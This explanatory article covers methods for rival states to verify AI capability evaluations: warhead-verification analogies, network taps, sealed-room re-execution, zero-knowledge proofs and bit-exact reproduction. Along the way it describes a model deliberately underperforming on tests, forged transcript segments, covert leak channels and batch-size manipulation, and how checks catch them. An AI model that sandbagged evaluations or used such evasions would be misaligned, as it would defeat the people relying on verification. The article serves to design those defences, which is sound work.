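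To guard against tampering, the inspector could supply ten copies of the equipment, and the host could take eight apart. If the inspector had altered two, the chance that the host left both intact would be 1 in 45. Dismantling a sample of processors uses the same idea, but here the host can understand every part. The demonstration used flat plates and no plutonium, and the final result excludes data affected by an unstable neutron source. The team also leaves open how to check the neutron source, the detector and the cables.

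### Where the reference warhead comes from

These comparisons show only that two objects match. If the reference is a fake, identical fakes will pass every test. Vavrek and colleagues call the authenticity of the reference an open question, because a complete answer depends on classified knowledge of how a country stores and moves its warheads.

The usual proposal is to take the reference warhead from a deployed weapon. Inspectors would arrive unannounced at a randomly chosen launch site and pick a warhead from a missile on active duty. The state could not know which missile they would pick, and putting dummies on its missiles would weaken its own deterrent.

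If 10 per cent of the deployed warheads were dummies, a randomly chosen reference would still have a 10 per cent chance of being one. With three independent picks, the chance that all three are dummies falls to 0.1 per cent, and inspectors would detect a mixture of real and fake warheads when they compared them. But inspectors need a separate reference for each warhead design, and a retired design may no longer be on any missile. They also have to keep the reference under guard from the missile to the test site. Princeton University (2016) listed questions that its experiment left unresolved, including how to obtain and confirm the reference and whether inspectors could safely fire neutrons at real warheads.

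No treaty has adopted any of these methods. New START expired in February 2026, and Kowitt and colleagues write that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of another state's warheads under an arms control agreement. The precedent shows that the physics works on test objects, but not that rival states would accept the procedure.

### What carries over to AI evaluations

The general approach carries over well to AI. An enclave that releases only "yes" is an information barrier, and it has the same problem, which is that both sides must trust it. The warhead protocol also shows that a prover's commitment followed by a verifier's random choice can achieve a lot without a trusted device. The reference problem applies to AI too, because a valid proof about a committed model does not show that this model is the one the verifier cares about.

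Taking a sample from active service is less helpful for AI models than for warheads, because a state has to put warheads on missiles to deter anyone but can use its strongest model entirely inside a laboratory. Weights are also easy to copy, so deleting a model proves little if a copy exists elsewhere, whereas dismantling a genuine warhead leaves the state with one fewer. A leak would be worse too, because a spy who copied the weights would need only computers to run them, while one who learned a warhead's design would still need plutonium and a factory.

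The main difference from warhead inspection is that a capability has no physical signature. A model can deliberately perform badly on a test, whereas the way plutonium absorbs neutrons doesn't depend on what its owner wants. Two models with different weights may also be equally good at breaking into computers, so comparing a model with a reference cannot show whether it has crossed a threshold. AI evaluators must therefore use the equivalent of the attribute approach, in which the prover knows the passing mark and can design a model around it. This most weakens claims that a model has not crossed a threshold, because no instrument can confirm the absence of a skill the way New START's inspectors could check for the absence of nuclear material with a neutron counter.

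Evaluators also cannot replace the computer with 500 parts that both sides can X-ray. They have to run a model to measure what it can do, and a large model needs chips with billions of transistors.

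## Re-running evaluations without chips that both states trust

Two states that don't trust the same chip, such as the United States and China, can each run the same computation on a machine they do trust. If the results match, neither has to trust the other's hardware. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, builds on this idea. Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to developing processors that two rival states could both trust. He writes that nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

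The design is meant to show that a data centre ran only the work its owner declared. Using it to check an evaluation score would be a new application.

### Recording the traffic

The inspected servers form a closed group, which can be as small as a few hundred AI chips. Every cable out of the group passes through a network tap, a device that copies traffic. The tap hashes the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes. The owner keeps the traffic, and the hashes serve as commitments to it.

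The owner has reason to worry about a rival's device that reads all its traffic, so the design sends the tap's output through an optical splitter. In its simplest form, a splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that light from one passes into both. The owner receives an exact copy of what the verifier receives, recomputes the hashes, and sees at once if the tap has sent anything else. A splitter contains no logic, so both sides can examine it under a microscope. The owner's relay converts the light to electricity and back before forwarding it, to remove signals hidden in the light or its timing. Another splitter lets the verifier's device confirm that the relay forwarded the right hashes.

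The owner could also try to hide messages in ordinary network traffic, using packet fields that the sender can choose freely, such as starting sequence numbers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway that overwrites these fields with random numbers the two sides generate jointly. They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. Simpler taps are already common. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices to record traffic on its Frankfurt exchange network.

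A tap cannot stop secret work inside the servers, but it makes the results hard to get out unrecorded. The owner might still use radio signals or power lines to send data out, and Cankaya considers it more realistic to hold such channels below about a thousand bits per second than to close them. At that speed, sending out a model with 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each would take about 50 years.

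### Repeating the work in a sealed room

After receiving the hashes, the verifier picks some at random, and the owner must produce the matching data. The data go to an air-gapped room in the owner's data centre, with no ordinary network connection to the outside. The room contains at least three groups of computers, each with different suppliers and software. The owner trusts one group, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts another. Every group repeats the same computation on the same data, and a result leaves the room only if they all agree.

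Even a state that makes its own chips would struggle to secure a fast AI processor and all its software. Cankaya therefore splits each group into a small security device and a fast machine that nobody has to trust. The security device gives the fast machine the recorded input but not the recorded output. With no answer to copy, the easiest way for the fast machine to match the record is to do the calculation. The security device then only has to compare two results, a task simple enough for a circuit that its owner can check completely.

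Unlike a test run on three vendors' enclaves, this arrangement includes the doubting state's own device among those whose outputs must match, so a false result cannot be released unless that device also produces it. But any party can block a true result by making its device output something else. A device could also leak information through deliberate mismatches, one bit each time, so the states would need to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

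Mismatches are hard to interpret because they may come from fraud, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If one segment in a million failed for innocent reasons, a check of 100,000 segments would have about a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. Cankaya wants the states to test the system for typical false alarms and agree beforehand on an investigation that would attribute each mismatch to error or malice, but he does not specify its form.

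The draft's second option is to replace the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs, so that no device belonging to the verifier would have to read the owner's data. Cankaya's estimates use zkLLM's proving times, which FlashProve and Sable have since greatly improved on. Rounding is another obstacle, because the taps record what ordinary GPUs produced, and nobody has yet shown how to reproduce a GPU's exact rounding inside a practical proof of a whole language model. The owner could avoid this problem by running an integer version of the model from the start.

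### Checking the invented evaluation

Applied to the claim that a model solved at least 50 of 100 cyber tasks, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The owner commits to its weights. The states fix the harness, the grader, the type of GPU and the software, and jointly draw the seed for the model's sampling.
2. The owner runs the model behind the taps. The practice systems run on the other side, so every command and reply crosses a tap.
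3. When the run has ended and the last hash has arrived, the verifier picks segments of the record at random.
4. The machines in the sealed room check the weights against the commitment and re-execute those segments.
5. They compare the new outputs with the recorded ones, and run the grader on all 100 transcripts.
6. If everything matches, the room releases one agreed result, "at least 50" or "below 50".

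Re-execution would also expose secret help, such as a hint that a human expert slipped to the model through a hidden channel. The hint would be missing from the record, so the recorded input would not produce the recorded output. The machines would have to check the practice systems too, by replaying the model's commands and comparing the replies with the recorded ones. Ordinary computers put the time and random numbers into their replies, so the states would need practice systems that always give the same replies to the same commands.

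In this version the owner's servers read the tasks, so the testing state could hardly use them again. To keep the tasks secret, the states could run the whole evaluation in the sealed room, with the weights on the verifier's machine and the tasks on the owner's machine. Only the walls and the controlled exit would then keep both in the room. A leak of a thousand bits per second would be tolerable for the owner's servers but far too fast here, because 100 secret strings of 32 bytes each could leak in 26 seconds. Cankaya therefore demands much stricter protection for the room, and points out that three racks of equipment are easier to guard than a data centre.

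Harack and colleagues had already proposed combining committed network records with later checks, but in a neutral data centre that both states build and secure. Their plan explicitly lets the verifier bring secret tests. The site determines who takes the greater risk, because the model's owner would have to send its weights abroad to a neutral centre, whereas in Cankaya's design the testing state would have to take its tasks into its rival's building.

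### How many segments to check

If 5 per cent of the segments are false, 60 random samples miss all of them with probability 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 0.046. The verifier therefore has a 95 per cent chance of catching the fraud, however long the record is. Rarer fraud takes more samples:

| Samples | 5% false | 1% false | 0.1% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 45% | 6% |
| 300 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
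| 3,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

These odds suit Cankaya's purpose. A state that secretly diverts a data centre to forbidden work must falsify many records to gain much, and because it wants to stay undetected, a single failed check can ruin its plan.

Falsifying a score takes far fewer changes. The hypothetical run contains 100 million tokens, or 100,000 segments of 1,000 tokens. Suppose the model really solved 40 tasks, and human experts found the secret strings for ten more. The owner could forge only the last segment of each of those ten transcripts, where the string appears. Sampling 60 segments would have a 0.6 per cent chance of finding a forged one, and sampling 3,000 would raise that to only about 26 per cent.

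For a crossing claim, the safe course is to re-execute everything the model wrote in the tasks it is supposed to have solved. If the verifier always checked the last segment of every solved task, the owner would move the forgery earlier, for instance by inserting an expert's idea as if the model had thought of it.

Two states could do this with little computing power. Anthropic measured FlashProve's proving time at 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary processing, so the 65 GPU-days estimated for proving the invented run correspond to less than one GPU-day of ordinary processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that generating text one token at a time, as the original run did, is often three to five times slower than processing a finished text. Repeating the run that way would take two to five GPU-days for each machine in the room. Very long texts would increase this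 time, as they increase proving time. Sampling is essential for monitoring a data centre that answers millions of requests a day, but a single evaluation that might trigger a halt is small enough to repeat in full.

### Telling rounding from tampering

All of this assumes that an honest re-run gives the same output. With ordinary GPU arithmetic it often doesn't, because the rounding depends on the order of the additions. For example, if every sum is rounded to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

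The differences in a real model are usually much smaller. For models that turn text into lists of numbers, *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports that changing how many texts a GPU processed together changed the results by at most about 10<sup>−7</sup> in 32-bit arithmetic and 10<sup>−4</sup> in 16-bit arithmetic. One 8-bit method gave differences of up to 0.03. When two possible next tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then diverges. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different replies.

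A verifier who only compares outputs would therefore accuse honest owners of fraud, a problem that *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also describes. Researchers have tried three main remedies.

Verde, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, makes different types of hardware add numbers in the same order, so the results agree to the last bit. Fixing the order can slow the model down. One set of programs whose output doesn't depend on the number of requests in a batch reduced throughput by about 20 per cent, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims that its own programs add minimal overhead.

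**Measuring the difference.** Karvonen and colleagues accept small differences and test whether they are small enough. The model gives each possible token *i* a score *ℓ*<sub>i</sub>. The sampler adds a random number *g*<sub>i</sub>, multiplied by a setting *T* called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. If both sides use the same seed, they have the same random numbers, and only rounding can separate their totals. For a claimed token *c*, the verifier calculates

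max<sub>i</sub>(*ℓ*<sub>i</sub> + *T g*<sub>i</sub>) − (*ℓ*<sub>c</sub> + *T g*<sub>c</sub>).

Suppose the verifier's best token has a total of 8.31. Rounding could explain the 0.01 gap to a claimed token with 8.30, but almost certainly not the 3.11 gap to one with 5.20. In the team's experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to tell almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly compressed the model's weights to 4 bits.

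The test averages the gaps over many tokens, so it detects a change that affects the whole run. A forged secret string affects perhaps twenty tokens in a million and would barely change the average, so the states should also check the largest individual gaps. Karvonen and colleagues describe variants of the test that give more weight to rare large gaps.

Tolerance for near-ties also gives a dishonest owner something like extra attempts. If a transcript has ten points where either of two tokens would pass, the owner can choose from up to 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) versions and submit one in which the model solves the task.

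*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) removes this freedom by reproducing the rounding exactly. Cankaya found that most of the apparent randomness follows fixed rules. Different GPUs of the same type gave bit-identical results when they ran the same software with the same settings. The number of requests a GPU handled together could change a result, but the content of the other requests never did. Even mixture-of-experts models processing texts of about 120,000 tokens gave identical results on repeated runs.

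The owner therefore has to record the type of GPU, the exact weights, the division of work between GPUs, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size, a single whole number, changes during a run. The method fails when parts of a GPU add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya traced this failure to certain programs for compressed weights, which affected one of the large models he tested, Kimi-K2-Thinking.

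He also wrote software that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how Nvidia GPUs round numbers. In tests on parts of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the software matched all 71 million intermediate values he compared in one attention block. A Chinese verifier could in principle use such software to check an American run on Chinese-made processors. This would guard against a back door in Nvidia's chips that distorted the original run and any repeat on Nvidia chips in the same way.

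The software is slow and does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, training or other makers' chips. The hypothetical run would occupy 100 server processors for about a day and a half, based on Cankaya's assumptions about processor speed and a tenfold allowance for imitating the GPU. Attention over texts of a million tokens could multiply that by more than ten. The verifier might repeat the run on GPUs and use the slow software only on a sample.

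Even if an evaluation can be reproduced exactly, an owner free to choose the batch size could manipulate the result. Changing the batch size can change the rounding, so the owner could try several sizes and submit the run with the result it prefers. The states should fix the batch size along with the other settings before the test.

### What each route asks of the states

Harack and colleagues found that many agreements on AI look verifiable without speculative new technology, but they did not think rules about data-centre computations could be verified in 2025. They thought this could change within a few years of serious effort. Two of the difficulties they describe directly affect threshold attestations.

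Transparency can conflict with security because evidence of compliance can expose information that a rival could use. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared their findings would help foreign powers attack his regime. The conflict is mild if the check reveals only what the agreement requires, or if the rival's spies already know anything else it reveals.

By that standard the three routes are much alike in their final output, which can be a single "yes" or "no". They differ in what else the owner must reveal and in what the doubter must trust:

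| Route | What the owner must open up | What the doubter relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | No building, though usually the model's architecture | Mathematics and its own checking software |
| Secure enclave | One machine, if the states guard it jointly | The chip makers and the guards |
| Joint re-execution | A data centre, with taps, sensors and inspectors | Its own device, the guards and the inspections |

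Joint re-execution means the doubting state no longer has to trust the chip maker, but the owner must give a rival much more access to its buildings. A military might refuse just to keep the location of its AI chips secret. Enclaves and network recording depend on different kinds of trust, and Harack and colleagues suggest using both. If an enclave and a joint re-execution gave the same score, a cheater would have had to defeat both systems to fake it.

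The other difficulty is that the absence of a capability is harder to prove than its presence. A zero-knowledge proof or an enclave report covers only the run it describes. Taps add evidence about the rest of the data centre, so Cankaya's design is the most useful of the three for supporting a claim that no model has crossed the threshold.

Such evidence works by elimination. A state has a limited number of AI chips, so the more of their work it can account for, the less computation is left for a secret project. But even a small unaccounted share can be a large amount of computation. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, and it accounts for 98 per cent of their work. In a year, the remaining 2 per cent could perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, two and a half times the EU AI Act's threshold for a large training run.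 Training an existing model a little further would need far less, and might be enough to take it across a capability threshold. The verifier must also know how many chips the state has, which it cannot learn from taps in declared data centres.

Physical sensors could help check what the recorded chips were doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests this approach with measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200. Such measurements reveal less than network traffic does, so they are also less likely to expose secrets.

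### What researchers and governments have accepted

Nobody has built Cankaya's complete system. He asks readers to correct his draft, which leaves basic questions open, such as how to install the taps securely and how to power the sealed room. He also sets ambitious goals of deploying the system in weeks or months and keeping its cost below 10 per cent of the monitored hardware's, ideally below 1 per cent.

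On 17 May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed the competing methods at a workshop organised by two AI safety non-profits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of the event, reports that Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that handles differences between repeated runs, and that Anjay Friedman of RAND led a discussion of how to log a model's inputs and outputs for later re-execution. According to the summary, reports from trusted chips in an adversary's data centre would probably not be enough on their own against a hostile state, and combining methods would be better. Harack takes a similar view, that enclaves are probably good enough for low- to medium-sensitivity work such as commercial models.

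Funding so far is modest and mostly private. The workshop's organisers offered quick research grants, and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving started an incubator for new organisations in the field. RAND and the companies Amodo and Lucid Computing were hiring people to build prototypes. The summary lists no government programme to fund such work.

Government institutes have made the most progress with enclaves. The British institute joined the 2024 rehearsal with Anthropic, and Singapore's tested Gemini in 2026, both with the companies' cooperation. Neither Harack and colleagues nor the workshop summary names a state that has accepted an enclave report, a zero-knowledge proof or a joint re-run as evidence about a rival's model.

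Governments might want such evidence. In an interview that Cankaya and colleagues quote, US Vice President JD Vance was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he did not know, because China might not pause too. He did not say what proof of a Chinese pause would satisfy him.

Past treaties suggest that how much assurance a state demands depends on how much it fears being deceived. Harack and colleagues note that governments worked on verification for decades before agreeing to the Chemical Weapons Convention. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without formal verification, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. A government that expects advanced AI to decide the balance of power would probably demand at least as much assurance as it did for chemical weapons.
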